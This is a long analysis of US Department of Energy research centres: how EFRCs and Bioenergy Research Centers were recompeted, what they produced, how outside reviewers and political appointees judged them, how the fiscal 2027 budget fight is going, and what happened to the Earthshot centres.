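The department publishes the start and end dates of every centre that closed up to 2022. The DOE Office of Science's *Energy Frontier Research Centers One Page Overviews* (2022) gives the dates of those still running that November. Together with the 2024 awards, these dates show how many first-round centres were still running after each competition.

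| After the round of | With a full award | With a two-year extension | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| 2014 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 2018 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2020 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 24 closures in 2014 were partly due to budget cuts, so they should not be counted as 24 failures. The stimulus money had run out and the yearly budget had fallen from $155 million to $100 million, so the department could fund 14 fewer centres. New centres replaced the other ten. In later rounds, some centres were not funded again because they did not reapply, but the department has not said which.

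Centres that started in 2018 did better at their first recompetition than those from 2009 or 2014. Only 22 of the 46 from 2009 and four of the ten from 2014 won a second full term, compared with 15 of the 22 from 2018. The other seven from 2018 got two-year extensions. One reason for the improvement may be that the programme grew from 46 centres in 2019 to 51 in late 2022.

A third full term is rare. Five of the 2009 centres got one, as did two of the ten from 2014 and one of the four from 2016. One of these centres, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studies how gases such as carbon dioxide change the materials that handle them. Georgia Tech called its third award, $13.2 million over four years, "unusual". No centre has yet had a fourth full term.

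These counts overstate how much the people changed, because some directors lost one centre and won another:

- Héctor Abruña's centre at Cornell University ended in 2014, and he started a new one there in 2018.
- William Tumas ran a centre at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until 2014. He then became director of a "new" one at the same laboratory that August.
- Michael Wasielewski's centre on solar energy at Northwestern University lasted from 2009 to 2020, the year he won one on quantum science.

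Recompetition made these scientists change their plans but did not push them out of the programme. That is probably good if they were strong researchers with a stale topic, but less so if they were simply better at writing proposals.

### A centre that found a way to separate lithium

In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy lists among its achievements a cheap membrane that separates lithium from the other elements in seawater and salty groundwater. An EFRC led by a national laboratory developed it. The department does not name the centre, but it is very likely Advanced Materials for Energy-Water Systems (AMEWS) at Argonne, since no other laboratory-led centre running in 2022 had a mission so close to this work.

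The membrane is made of vermiculite, a common clay. The researchers did four things:

1. They split the clay into extremely thin layers.
2. They stacked the layers again, so that dissolved elements would have to pass through the narrow gaps between them.
3. They propped the layers apart with pillars of aluminum oxide, because the clay would otherwise break down in water.
4. They added sodium ions, which made the membrane sort other ions by both size and charge.

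Sorting by charge matters because salt water contains other ions about as small as lithium, such as magnesium, which carries two charges while lithium carries one.

The department chose AMEWS in 2018, when energy and water was one of the priority subjects, and renewed it in 2022. The center set out to understand how dissolved substances behave in confined spaces and near electrically charged surfaces, not to mine lithium. Two of its four goals were to control how ions move through such spaces and to capture substances present in tiny amounts. The other two concerned catalysts that work in water. None had a numerical target or a deadline. A useful membrane was a plausible result, but nobody had promised one.

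The department says further development may allow the recovery of other valuable elements. It does not give a price for the lithium, the rate at which water passes through the membrane or how long the clay lasts. A company would need all three before it built a plant, but the centre does not have to supply them. Argonne's centre now has to win a place in the 2026 competition, which includes critical minerals but no longer includes water.

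### What the programme produced, and who has checked

In its March 2026 announcement, the Department of Energy said that since 2009 the programme had:

- supported 107 centres at more than 190 institutions in 43 states and Washington, D.C.
- trained more than 6,200 students and postdoctoral researchers
- published more than 17,000 peer-reviewed papers
- filed 780 patent applications and received 270 patents
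- helped 135 companies that "have benefited from EFRC-enabled innovations".

The new centres in each round do add up to 107. The other figures are harder to check. A company may have benefited by licensing a patent or by reading a paper, and the department does not say how many of the 135 exist because of a centre. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers trained was already at least 5,400 in DOE Office of Science's *Energy Frontier Research Centers* (2019). The department has probably changed how it counts them, because the total would otherwise have grown by only about 800 in more than six years, during which it started 25 new centres and renewed many others.

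The seven funding rounds to 2024 total about $2.2 billion, or roughly $130,000 per paper, compared with about $240,000 per paper for the first battery hub. The difference favours the EFRCs, but the hub also had to build prototypes, and authors often credit the same paper to several funders. More importantly, these figures have no comparison group, and the department would have got papers, patents and trained students from $2.2 billion however it had divided the money.

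The most useful outside evaluation comes from the advisory board's 2014 task force, chaired by the physicist Cherry Murray. It reviewed the EFRCs, hubs, Bioenergy Research Centers and ARPA-E together. Over about four months, its members read documents and earlier reviews, held four conference calls and met twice in person. They questioned federal officials and the directors of every hub and Bioenergy Research Center, but the report mentions no talks with EFRC directors, so their view of the EFRCs seems to have depended mostly on officials and documents.

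The task force thought the EFRCs had the right scope and funding and said they "appear to be progressing as planned". It found the progress of the larger centres, above all the hubs, "less clear". According to the task force, the department's own reviews in 2012 and 2013 concluded that the EFRCs had made progress that would have been unlikely if the department had funded the same scientists separately. This is the most important claim for the whole programme, but it was the reviewers' judgment, and the task force gives no comparison with scientists who had separate grants.

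By 2019 the department was saying that the task force and a Committee of Visitors, a panel of outside experts that checks how an office runs its awards, had both found the programme "highly successful". The task force's summary was more restrained. The task force had also advised the department to get periodic reviews from a disinterested body such as the National Research Council.

A 2026 National Academies study gave stronger evidence on ARPA-E by comparing the projects the agency funded with those it turned down. The funded projects were much more likely to get patents and further investment, according to Grist. They may have been better projects to begin with, so this is not proof either. But the department could make the same comparison for the EFRCs. It has the names of the 58 teams that wrote full proposals in 2018 and lost, and it could see what they published afterwards.

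### What several dozen centres can do that one hub can't

**Dropping a topic** is easier when only a few centres work on it. From 2014 the department had three EFRCs on storing carbon dioxide underground, at Berkeley Lab, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Illinois. All three ended in July 2018, while the programme continued. In 2022 the department returned to the subject with a different team and approach, starting a centre at the University of Minnesota on storing carbon in minerals.

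The department can also add topics quickly. Researchers held the workshop on microelectronics after the 2018 call went out, and by 2020 microelectronics was one of the subjects in the next competition. The battery hub, by contrast, waited nearly four years for Congress. New EFRCs also need appropriations, but the department doesn't have to persuade Congress of each subject separately.

The third advantage is that reviewers could compare teams. By Lewis-Burke Associates' grouping, the 2018 round left the department with eight centres on energy storage. Three were new, two had won another full term, and three had money only to finish their work. Reviewers could compare these battery teams' records. When the department renewed its first battery hub that summer, it had no rival hub to compare it with. The centres' reviewers had no common test, though, and a panel choosing between a battery centre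 and one on superconductors is partly choosing between subjects.

The department has used this freedom only at the end of a term. The 2014 awards came with a progress review in the second year, yet none of the 53 centres that had closed by 2022 closed mid-term. By contrast, ARPA-E, which uses go/no-go milestones, had cancelled about 15 of some 360 projects by early 2014. An EFRC whose main idea fails in its first year can therefore expect to keep its funding for three more years, although its director can move the money to other work. The task force accepted this kind of failure and wanted milestones that would show whether an idea was right, since a centre that disproves its own hypothesis has still learned something.

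The programme's main weakness is that no centre has to deliver a working technology. Each first-round centre on energy storage could meet the terms of its award without anyone building a better battery. Adding centres doesn't solve this, because separate teams don't have to make their materials compatible. The first battery hub was required to do so but still fell short.

In principle, a hub could take over when a group of EFRCs had done enough basic science. Something close to this happened in North Carolina, where the solar fuels EFRC ended in July 2020, the year the university began to lead the CHASE hub. But CHASE also does basic research, so although the chemists gained a larger team, no one was assigned to develop a product.

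## What did almost twenty years of funding produce at the Bioenergy Research Centers?

The three institutions that the department chose in 2007 to lead Bioenergy Research Centers still lead them, and each is in its fourth five-year term. No hub or EFRC has lasted as long, so the bioenergy centres offer the best evidence of what a hub-sized team does with sustained funding. They were also the department's closest precedent when Chu proposed the hubs.

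The centers' scientists have published more than 5,000 papers and recorded more than 1,000 inventions. The centers were first meant to make ethanol from the woody parts of plants affordable, but that fuel never reached the market in significant quantities.

### The mission in 2007

American ethanol came mostly from corn. President George W. Bush wanted the country to use 20 percent less gasoline within ten years, which would take far more ethanol than corn could supply. He also wanted cellulosic ethanol, which is made from stalks, grasses and wood, to compete with gasoline on cost by 2012.

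In June 2007 the department promised up to $375 million over five years for three centres to do the science behind this goal (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Selects Three Centers for Advanced Bioenergy Research*, 2007). They were the BioEnergy Science Center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the Joint BioEnergy Institute, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That October the Department of Energy (2007) added nearly $30 million so they could start work immediately.

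The department expected the centres to be fully running by 2009, only three years before Bush's deadline. In February 2007, before the centres had begun their research, it also offered up to $385 million for six biorefineries, which it expected to make more than 130 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol a year.

### How a tree becomes fuel

Yeast can easily ferment the sugar from corn starch. Wood and grass contain sugar too, but most of it is locked up in the cell walls. Getting it out and turning it into fuel takes four steps:

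1. Farmers grow the crop. Candidates such as switchgrass and poplar have had far less breeding than corn or wheat.
2. A factory breaks the crop down. Heat or chemicals loosen the cell walls, and then enzymes cut the cellulose, a long chain of glucose, into single sugars. Lignin, which helps to make wood stiff, gets in the way, and the enzymes are expensive.
3. Microbes convert the sugars into fuel. Some of the sugars come from hemicellulose, another part of the cell wall, and are harder to use than glucose.
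4. The factory separates the fuel and sells it, along with anything useful it can make from the leftovers.

Each step affects the next. The treatment that opens up the cell walls also leaves compounds that poison the microbes, and the fuel itself can poison them at high concentrations. A crop that breaks down more easily would need a milder treatment, which should leave fewer of these compounds. This was a good reason to put plant scientists, enzyme chemists and microbiologists in one centre, much as JCAP brought together specialists in catalysts, membranes and light absorbers.

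The centres worked on the first three steps at once. The Department of Energy's *Bioenergy Research Centers*, a summary of the first ten years, describes crops with altered lignin and a search for new enzymes in termite guts, cow stomachs, compost and hot springs. Researchers also tried to breed or engineer a microbe, or a mixture of microbes, that would break down the cellulose and ferment the sugar. That would combine the second and third steps and could save a factory the cost of enzymes.

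Scientists at the Great Lakes centre engineered poplars that are easier to break down and developed a process for making plastics from plant sugars that the University of Wisconsin–Madison calls ready for industry (*Bioenergy Research Centers mark discovery milestone*).

A more recent result concerns the sugars in the third step. Ordinary yeast uses up the glucose first and leaves most of the other sugars until later, so a factory has to wait for the yeast to finish or waste part of the crop. In September 2026, Biomass Magazine published the department's account of a yeast strain from the Illinois centre that uses several sugars at the same time. This is a useful advance on a problem that the first centres were already studying in their first decade.

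It is hard to tell how much any of this lowered the cost of fuel. According to the department, biorefineries could break down some of the new crops "much more cost effectively" than the leading energy crops of the time. But neither its ten-year summary nor the centres' progress reports for 2025 and 2026 give a yield or price per gallon from before or after the work. This is a serious gap because the original mission was about cost.

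### What the centres count

The reports give totals for papers, inventions, patents and companies. The table compares the ten-year totals with the totals up to July 2025 in the centres' own *Delivering Advanced Biofuels & Bioproducts to the Marketplace* (2025).

| | 2007–2017, three centres | To July 2025, four centres since 2017 | Added since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,696 | 5,303 | 2,607 |
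| Inventions recorded | 619 | 1,030 | 411 |
| Patent applications | 397 | 916 | 519 |
| Patents | 101 | 332 | 231 |
| Licences and options | 199 | 361 | 162 |
| Start-ups | 14 | 27 | 13 |

By May 2026 the centres had launched 29 start-ups and trained more than 4,000 students and postdoctoral researchers, according to the centres' 2026 report. The report does not say how many of the companies are still in business or whether any sells fuel.

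Patents more than tripled after 2017, but a patent often comes years after the invention, so some of that growth reflects inventions made in the first decade. The three original centres each recorded about 21 new inventions a year until 2017, while the four centres since then have averaged about 13 each. The Illinois centre was new, but that can explain only part of the fall, because the other three would have averaged about 17 even if Illinois had recorded none.

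The centres had cost roughly $1.6 billion by the end of fiscal 2025. This estimate assumes that the first three had each received about as much by 2017 as the Great Lakes centre, which got $267 million according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOE selects Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center for federal funding* (2017). It also assumes that the department then paid all four what it planned. The total comes to about $300,000 per paper, more than twice as much as for the EFRCs, but about $5 million per patent, against about $8 million for the EFRCs. The lower cost per patent fits the centres' mission, which was closer to a product, though universities and laboratories also differ in what they choose to patent.

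### Two decisions to continue

In 2017 the department held an open competition with outside reviewers, and all three original lead institutions won again. Oak Ridge's centre returned under a new name, the Center for Bioenergy Innovation. The department added a fourth centre, the Center for Advanced Bioenergy and Bioproducts Innovation at the University of Illinois. The Department of Energy (2017) announced $40 million for the first year of all four. It soon raised Illinois's share from $4 million to $15 million and planned to give that centre $115 million over five years (University of Illinois' *DOE Funds $115M Bioenergy Center* (2017)).

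In March 2023, the Department of Energy (2023) renewed all four centres for up to $590 million without an open competition, after outside reviewers judged each centre on its previous five years. Each got $27.5 million in the first year, according to Berkeley Lab (2023), so each is now more than twice as large as a current battery or solar-fuel hub.

The leaders have changed little either. Jay Keasling became head of the Berkeley institute in 2007 and was its chief executive in 2026, and Timothy Donohue was still running the Great Lakes centre when the four centres together passed 1,000 inventions. This continuity helps scientists who work on trees, which take years to grow. But it also means the department has never had to find out whether a different team would have done better with the same money.

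### How much cellulosic fuel the country got

In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to blend cellulosic biofuel into the country's fuel supply. The required amount was to reach 500 million gallons in 2012, 1 billion in 2013 and 16 billion by 2022, according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency.

| Year | Target in the 2007 law | What producers made |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1 billion gallons | 810,185 gallons |
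| 2017 | 5.5 billion gallons | About 300 million gallons |
| 2022 | 16 billion gallons | Under 10 million gallons of ethanol |

The 2013 figure comes from Nextgov's *The Brutal Bust in Next-Generation Biofuels in One Chart* (2014). The 2017 figure, from *Failure to Launch* by the ICCT, a clean-transport research group, covers everything the law counts as cellulosic, including vehicle fuel from landfill gas. The 2022 figure, from Dale's *What happened?* (2024), covers only ethanol from plants, the fuel the centres had set out to make possible. By that measure, the country made less than a thousandth of what Congress had planned.

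The wider category has grown since then but is still far below the law's goal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the yearly requirements, partly waived the 2025 requirement because producers had not made enough, according to its *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026). The reduced requirement was 1.21 billion credits (EPA (2026)), each representing about as much energy as a gallon of ethanol. That is about a thirteenth of the 16 billion gallons planned for 2022.

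The price goal was also missed. *Stochastic Process Optimization of an Integrated Biorefinery* (2021) lists Abengoa, DowDuPont and Beta Renewables among the producers that suspended operations or filed for bankruptcy because they could not compete with cheap petroleum. Beta Renewables had opened the world's first commercial cellulosic ethanol plant. The fuel was already too expensive to make in volume under the Bush and Obama administrations, although Scientific American's *How a Government Program to Get Ethanol from Plants Failed* reports that some in the industry blame decisions at the EPA under Scott Pruitt, who ran it in 2017 and 2018.

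### Was the biology the obstacle?

Many of the problems arose outside the centres' laboratories. According to the 2021 paper, biorefineries typically run at about half their capacity in the first year because wood chips and chopped grass are hard to move through the machinery. Dale blames the lack of large systems for growing the crops, transporting them, refining them, delivering the fuel and selling it. The country had spent $10 billion of public and private money on cellulosic ethanol without putting these systems in place. The centres could improve trees and yeasts, but they could not build a national supply chain for switchgrass.

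Physics Today's *Whatever happened to cellulosic ethanol?* (2022) lists immature technology among the reasons the fuel fell short, along with falling oil prices, overoptimistic investors and uncertain regulation. Lawmakers had badly overestimated how ready the technology was, and plant cell walls were much harder to turn into alcohol than corn starch. This supports the original case for the centres, because the government had mandated billions of gallons of a fuel while basic research was still needed on how to make it.

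Land use would probably have caused trouble if the fuel had succeeded. The centres plan to grow energy crops on land that is poor for food. John DeCicco, an energy researcher interviewed for Physics Today, argued that farmers who were paid to grow switchgrass or fast-growing trees would plant them on the best land they could get. Breeding a crop that tolerates poor soil does not give farmers a reason to plant it there.

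### From ethanol to jet fuel and chemicals

The department widened the mission in 2017 to include chemicals and other products from plants. The centres had already begun work on fuels such as isobutanol and on substitutes for gasoline, diesel and jet fuel. The substitutes, called "drop-in" fuels, work in existing engines and pipelines and hold as much energy per gallon as the petroleum fuels they replace, while ethanol holds about a third less than gasoline. By 2023 Oak Ridge's Center for Bioenergy Innovation was concentrating on jet fuel.

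The change made commercial sense. A biorefinery that sells a valuable chemical along with its fuel does not have to cover all its costs from fuel sales. Aircraft are much harder than cars to run on batteries, so demand for liquid jet fuel should last longer than demand for gasoline.

The department also changed its public reasons for funding the centres. In 2007 it wanted to reduce gasoline use. In 2023 it stressed net-zero emissions, and its latest budget request, *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, stresses the use of AI in the centres' research and American leadership in biotechnology. The same request would more than halve the budget of the programme that pays for the centres.

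### Did the centres outlast their purpose?

The case for long funding is strongest for research on plants and microbes. It takes years to identify the genes that control a cell wall, change them, grow the tree and test it in a field. A three-year project could do one of these, but would probably end before anyone knew whether the changed wood made a better fuel. Long funding also let the centres turn to chemicals and jet fuel when ethanol failed, because the scientists and equipment were already in place. The department had asked the centres for basic research, and they had never promised to meet the President's 2012 price goal themselves.

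The commercial plan that justified the first awards had collapsed by the middle of the 2010s. After that, the centres could always show reviewers more papers and patents, but their mission included no numerical measure that would have shown when to stop. Keasling was still promising "new fuels that will be in our tanks" in the centres' 2026 report. The University of Wisconsin–Madison cites economists who estimate that public research returns at least $5 for every dollar, but that estimate covers public science in general, so it is weak evidence of whether these four centres were a good investment.

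I think the first ten years were worth funding even though the fuel failed, because nobody could have known in 2007 how far better crops and enzymes would bring down the price. The second decade is harder to defend on the published record. The centres may well have become good laboratories for plant biotechnology, but if so, the department should compare them with other ways of funding that research, and it has published no such comparison. It should also have asked them for a cost per gallon, even a modelled one like the battery hub's estimates for batteries it had not yet built.

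## Who decides whether a centre continues?

Outside scientists review a centre's work and advise the department on whether to renew it. The President and Congress decide whether to fund the renewal. So far, reviewers have mostly determined which teams continue, while politicians have determined which kinds of centre exist. Politicians can act much faster than reviewers. The department chose its Earthshot Research Centers in 2023, and within about two years the budget line that helped pay for them had no money.

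### How reviewers judge a centre

The Office of Science applies the same four tests to a hub as to a small grant. Outside scientists consider, in order of importance, the merit of the research, the method, the team and its equipment, and whether the budget is reasonable. They advise a federal official, who makes the choice and may pass over a well-rated team because the programme already has one like it or because the money has run out.

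Once a centre is running, a programme manager at the department reads its reports and talks to its director. Panels of outside scientists also review it, usually every year for a hub and around the middle of the term for an EFRC. A bad review can lead a director to drop a project or replace a manager, but it rarely closes the centre. Missed milestones rarely close a centre either, unlike at ARPA-E.

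Fixing a centre's problems can be slow. Reviewers found the buildings hub badly managed in 2012, but it did not get a new director and a single purpose until 2014, after a Senate committee had told the department to close it.

The end of a term is a harder test. In a renewal, reviewers judge a centre mainly on its own record and plans. In a recompetition, it also has to beat new applicants. Excluding the two hubs under the manufacturing office, six hubs have reached the end of a first term, and the department gave five of them a second. The EFRCs had to compete, and 41 of the 78 that started in 2009, 2014 and 2018 won a second full term. This gap suggests that renewal is easier to pass than recompetition, although budget cuts caused some of the EFRC losses.

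Recompetition has not been much of a threat to the largest centres, though. The department has held three open contests for topics on which it already had a hub or a Bioenergy Research Center: plant-based fuels in 2017, fuels from sunlight in 2020 and batteries (decided in 2024). All five institutions that were leading centres on those topics won again, and the department added one newcomer each time (Illinois, North Carolina and Stanford).

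The five may have been the best applicants. They also had an advantage in review, because one of the four criteria is the quality of the team and its equipment, and the department had spent ten years paying for both. Few other institutions can assemble a dozen partners for a contest they will probably lose. The most useful result of these contests may have been the addition of new teams, since reviewers can now compare two teams on batteries and two on solar fuels.

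### Who checks the department's own work?

The Office of Science asks outsiders to examine its staff as well as its centres. Every few years a Committee of Visitors reads a programme's files on both successful and rejected applications. It checks whether managers picked suitable reviewers, recorded their reasons and followed up on progress. The committee does not judge the research again, so it can conclude that a programme is well run without learning whether its centres were worth the money.

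The inspector general's 2013 audit of the hubs did not settle that question either. The 2014 task force relied heavily on the department's own reviews, and it asked for regular checks by a disinterested body.

ARPA-E did get an outside evaluation, which the 2007 law authorizing the agency required. In June 2017 the National Academies reported no sign that ARPA-E was failing or needed reform. President Trump had proposed closing the agency a few weeks earlier, but Congress kept it and raised its budget. It is impossible to say how much the report mattered, but members who wanted to save ARPA-E had a favourable assessment from outside the department, which the buildings hub's supporters lacked in 2013.

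The department's capacity to review its centres has probably shrunk. It lost 3,050 federal employees in 2025, according to *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Some job postings have stayed open for months. In 2025 the department also replaced the Office of Science's six advisory committees, one for each main field, with a single committee. The old committees had appointed the visitors, and each knew its own field well.

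### When the department's leaders step in

Political appointees at the department can also overrule reviewers or stop an award early. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have senior appointees check new grants against the administration's priorities and to treat peer review as advice. That October the department announced it was cancelling 321 awards worth about $7.6 billion. These included awards from ARPA-E but none from the Office of Science, which funds the EFRCs and most of the hubs.

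Money that Congress has already granted can also be cancelled before the department commits it to a recipient. The 2027 request would cancel $15.2 billion left over from the 2021 infrastructure law, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026). FAS says the administration also wants to redirect money meant for the Regional Clean Hydrogen Hubs to power plants, the grid and new supercomputers. Congress had funded the hydrogen programme in advance, which was supposed to protect it from yearly budget fights.

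Under a new rule announced in the same budget document, researchers could not use federal money to publish results unless a law required it or an agency had approved it in advance. Papers are the main product of an EFRC, and reviewers rely on them at renewal, so a centre might need official permission to use federal money to publish the work the department will judge it on.

### What new presidents asked for and what Congress gave

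Presidents usually show what they think of a programme in their first full budget. The table compares the first requests after the changes of administration in 2017, 2021 and 2025 with what Congress provided.

| Programme | First budget after | Money the year before | President's request | Congress gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 2017 | $5.39 billion | $4.47 billion | $6.26 billion |
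| | 2021 | $7.03 billion | $7.44 billion | $7.48 billion |
| | 2025 | $8.24 billion | $7.09 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Biological and Environmental Research | 2017 | $612 million | $349 million | $673 million |
| | 2021 | $753 million | $828 million | $815 million |
| | 2025 | $870 million | $395 million | $854 million |
| ARPA-E | 2017 | $306 million | $20 million, to close it | $353 million |
| | 2021 | $427 million | $500 million | $450 million |
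| | 2025 | $460 million | $200 million | $350 million |

Congress rejected most of the cuts President Trump proposed, and after the 2017 change it raised all three budgets instead. President Biden asked for increases. Congress gave the Office of Science slightly more than he requested, but gave ARPA-E less than a third of the increase he wanted. He also requested $200 million through the department for a second agency like ARPA-E, focused on climate technology, but Congress gave it nothing from the department's budget.

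ARPA-E's record shows that Congress has become less protective. President Trump proposed closing the agency in each of the four budgets of his first term, and Congress raised its funding every time. For 2026 he asked for a cut of more than half, and Congress agreed to 24 percent, the first large reduction it had accepted.

The first Trump administration asked for less research money overall, but it expanded the Bioenergy Research Centers from three to four, renewed the battery hub, started the desalination hub and replaced the solar fuels hub with two new ones. So a low budget request does not always mean that the department's leaders will close centres if Congress provides the money anyway.

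### The fight over fiscal 2027

The President's latest request treats the programmes very differently. The table's budget figures come from the Department of Energy and the House Science Committee. The House bill's figures for individual centres come from *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026), written for the American Geophysical Union.

| Programme, in millions | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change from 2026 | House bill |
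|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery hubs | $25.9 | $25.9 | $25.9 | None | $25.9 |
| Solar fuels hubs | $20.8 | $20.8 | $20.8 | None | $20.7 |
| EFRCs | $130 | $130 | $118.6 | −9% | $130 |
| Earthshot centres (Basic Energy Sciences only) | $7 | $0 | $0 | None | None listed |
| Biological and Environmental Research | $870 | $854 | $396 | −54% | $800 |
| ARPA-E | $460 | $350 | $200.3 | −43% | $300 |

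The centres look safer than the ordinary grants in the same programme. Six budget lines in Basic Energy Sciences pay mainly for single researchers and small groups, with some money for quantum and microelectronics centres. Together they would fall by 49 percent, from $673 million to $344 million. The line for research with x-rays, neutrons and electrons would lose three quarters of its money, while the hubs would lose nothing.

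Universities and their allies have organized against the cuts. AAU, the association of leading research universities, published a letter from the Energy Sciences Coalition that asks Congress for $9.5 billion for the Office of Science, including the full $130 million for the EFRCs. The coalition estimates that the cuts would reduce the number of researchers working on the department's science by more than 5,000.

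The $11 million cut to the EFRCs would probably not close any centre, but it would remove the chance to start more in 2027. The department says its money that year would go only to awards it had already made. The 2026 competition would need about $88 million a year and the 2024 awards at most about $30 million, for a total of roughly $118 million, almost exactly the request.

The House bill would give the centres almost exactly what they had in 2026. It would raise the budget for Basic Energy Sciences as a whole by 4 percent from the 2026 figure of $2.68 billion given by Villafranca and the House Science Committee, or by 10 percent from the $2.53 billion in the department's own table.

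House appropriators approved the bill in committee on party lines (Mondaq, *A Bipartisan Bright Spot*, 2026), and House leaders scheduled a floor debate for late June (Picon, *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*, 2026). No regular spending bill had become law when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law signed on 2 September continues funding at largely 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

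The Senate committee released its own draft in November, with $54.2 billion for the whole department, about $4 billion more than the House. Representative Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee had expected a final bill before the stopgap ran out (Defense Daily, *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*). But in early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap into late March (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, 2026). Democrats were set to take over the House in January (Mintz, *Washington Update*, 2026), so a different majority may write the final bill.

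Stopgap funding bills are better for the centres than the President's request would be, because they keep funding at about last year's level. They provide nothing for the Earthshot centres, which had no funding last year.

### What happened to the Energy Earthshots

Jennifer Granholm, Energy Secretary under President Biden, launched the Energy Earthshots in June 2021. Each set a goal for one technology, usually a price to reach within about ten years. Among them were:

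- clean hydrogen at $1 per kilogram, when it cost about $5
- storage that can run for ten hours or more, at a tenth of the cost
- removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it for less than $100 a ton
- electricity from engineered geothermal wells at $45 per megawatt-hour by 2035, a cut of 90 percent
- electricity from floating offshore wind farms, also at $45 by 2035, a cut of more than 70 percent.

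The Earthshot goals resembled the battery hub's five-five-five target, but the department did not assign them to any one team. The applied offices were to develop the technology, and the Office of Science would pay for the basic research they still needed. In September 2023 the department announced $264 million for eleven Earthshot Research Centers and eighteen smaller university teams. Argonne's centre looked for a way to make steel with electricity instead of a blast furnace. The Pacific Northwest laboratory led one centre on floating wind and another on the underground rock that geothermal wells depend on.

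Several Office of Science programmes shared the cost. Basic Energy Sciences contributed $7 million in 2025, half from its materials budget and half from its chemistry budget. That was a small part of the total, since eleven centres the size of the smallest EFRCs would need at least $33 million a year.

The department's budget table does not explain the drop to zero in 2026 or show when each centre stopped work. The four-year awards would have run to about 2027, and some centres could have continued into 2026 with leftover money. The programme's latest list of achievements includes the EFRC clay membrane that separates lithium but nothing from an Earthshot centre.

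The centres probably closed, or will close, because they served the previous president's goals. The new administration had turned against several of those goals. According to FAS, its 2027 request for ARPA-E explicitly ends work on direct air capture, which is one way to reach the carbon removal goal. Poor results are an unlikely explanation. The centres were about two years old when fiscal 2026 began, which is early to judge basic research, and eleven teams on such different subjects would probably not all have failed at once.

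### Why did some programmes survive?

The comparison covers only a handful of programmes and three changes of president, and the programmes differ in many ways. The evidence is enough to rule out some simple explanations, but not to measure how much any one factor mattered.

A focus on basic science seems to help in Congress. Compared with 2026, the House bill would raise funding for Basic Energy Sciences and make larger cuts to offices closer to the market: 6 percent from Biological and Environmental Research, 14 percent from ARPA-E, and 39 percent from the applied office for critical minerals and efficiency. But the Earthshot centres also did basic research, and so do the small groups whose grants the President would halve.

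The President's proposed funding depends more on the subject than on the type of research. Within the biological and environmental programme, the coalition's letter shows funding for earth and environmental systems research, which includes climate science, falling by 89 percent. Biological research, which covers the Bioenergy Research Centers, would fall by 45 percent. Critical minerals are a favoured subject, and FAS reports large increases for mining technology. But the office for advanced materials and manufacturing would still lose 19 percent, so the critical materials hub's topic may not protect it.

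National laboratories have influential supporters in Congress. Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the department's spending bill, represents the district that includes Oak Ridge National Laboratory. But national laboratories, including Oak Ridge, led all eleven Earthshot centres, and that did not save the programme. Universities lead three of the four current hubs under the Office of Science and many of the EFRCs, and the budget request treats the university-led hubs no worse than Argonne's. A member of Congress who wants to help a laboratory can also protect its total budget while letting one centre end.

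The EFRCs have involved institutions in 43 states, which gives many members of Congress a reason to like them and helps explain why a national coalition asked for their $11 million by name. Wide distribution may help a programme, but it is not necessary. The hubs involve far fewer institutions, yet both the President and the House would keep the hubs' funding flat.

Programmes also survive by changing how they are described. In the department's budget table, one materials programme supports "clean energy-relevant technologies" in the column for 2026 and "energy-relevant technologies" in the column for 2027. The justification for the EFRCs now mentions their contribution to the Genesis Mission, the department's plan to use AI and its laboratories' data to speed up research. The EFRCs can make such changes easily because each competition has new topics. This was harder for the Earthshots because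 their name referred to a president's policy.

The 2027 request lists enhanced geothermal energy among the technologies that Basic Energy Sciences exists to advance, yet the budget line that funded the Earthshot centres, including the one on geothermal rock, still has no money. This suggests the centres lost funding because of their name rather than their subject, although the department may be funding similar work under another heading.

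New wording also offers limited protection. The request mentions the Genesis Mission throughout its account of the materials and chemistry grants but would still cut them by about half. Those grants have a long history but no distinct name, which makes them harder for a coalition or a member of Congress to defend.

The explanation that best fits the record is that older programmes are harder to close. The Bioenergy Research Centers date from 2007, the EFRCs and ARPA-E from 2009, and the first hubs from 2010. By 2017 each had former students, partner companies and years of results to show Congress. The Earthshot centres had barely hired their staff when the administration changed. The buildings hub was less than three years into its work when the Senate committee tried to close it.

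A programme's age could be a result of its political strength as well as a cause, because weak programmes end early. The hubs are also less secure than their level funding suggests. The 2027 money would pay for the last year of the battery hubs' term, so the administration has only agreed to finish what the department started in 2024. Its 2028 request will be the first to show whether it wants another battery hub.

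## Does it help to put researchers in one place?

There is good evidence that scientists who share a building are more likely to start working together, but it is less certain that sharing a building improves their work. In arguing for the hubs, Chu said he expected a team under one roof to solve a problem faster than the same people scattered across the country. Researchers who study scientific teams have mostly counted partnerships, papers and citations, and have seldom measured how long a team takes to solve an assigned problem.

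### Why a shared building might help

Supporters of co-location, which means placing a centre's researchers in one building or on one site, usually give four reasons for it. Researchers who meet by chance may find that they can help each other. They can correct errors quickly. If a membrane in a solar-fuel device leaks gas, for example, the chemist who made it can inspect it the same afternoon. They come to trust each other, which makes it easier to admit that an experiment has failed. They can also share equipment that no single group could afford.

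Cummings (2010), in *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, drew on earlier research to list the problems of working at a distance. Distant colleagues have fewer informal conversations, have less knowledge in common and know less about each other's work. They also have more delays, misunderstandings and local distractions.

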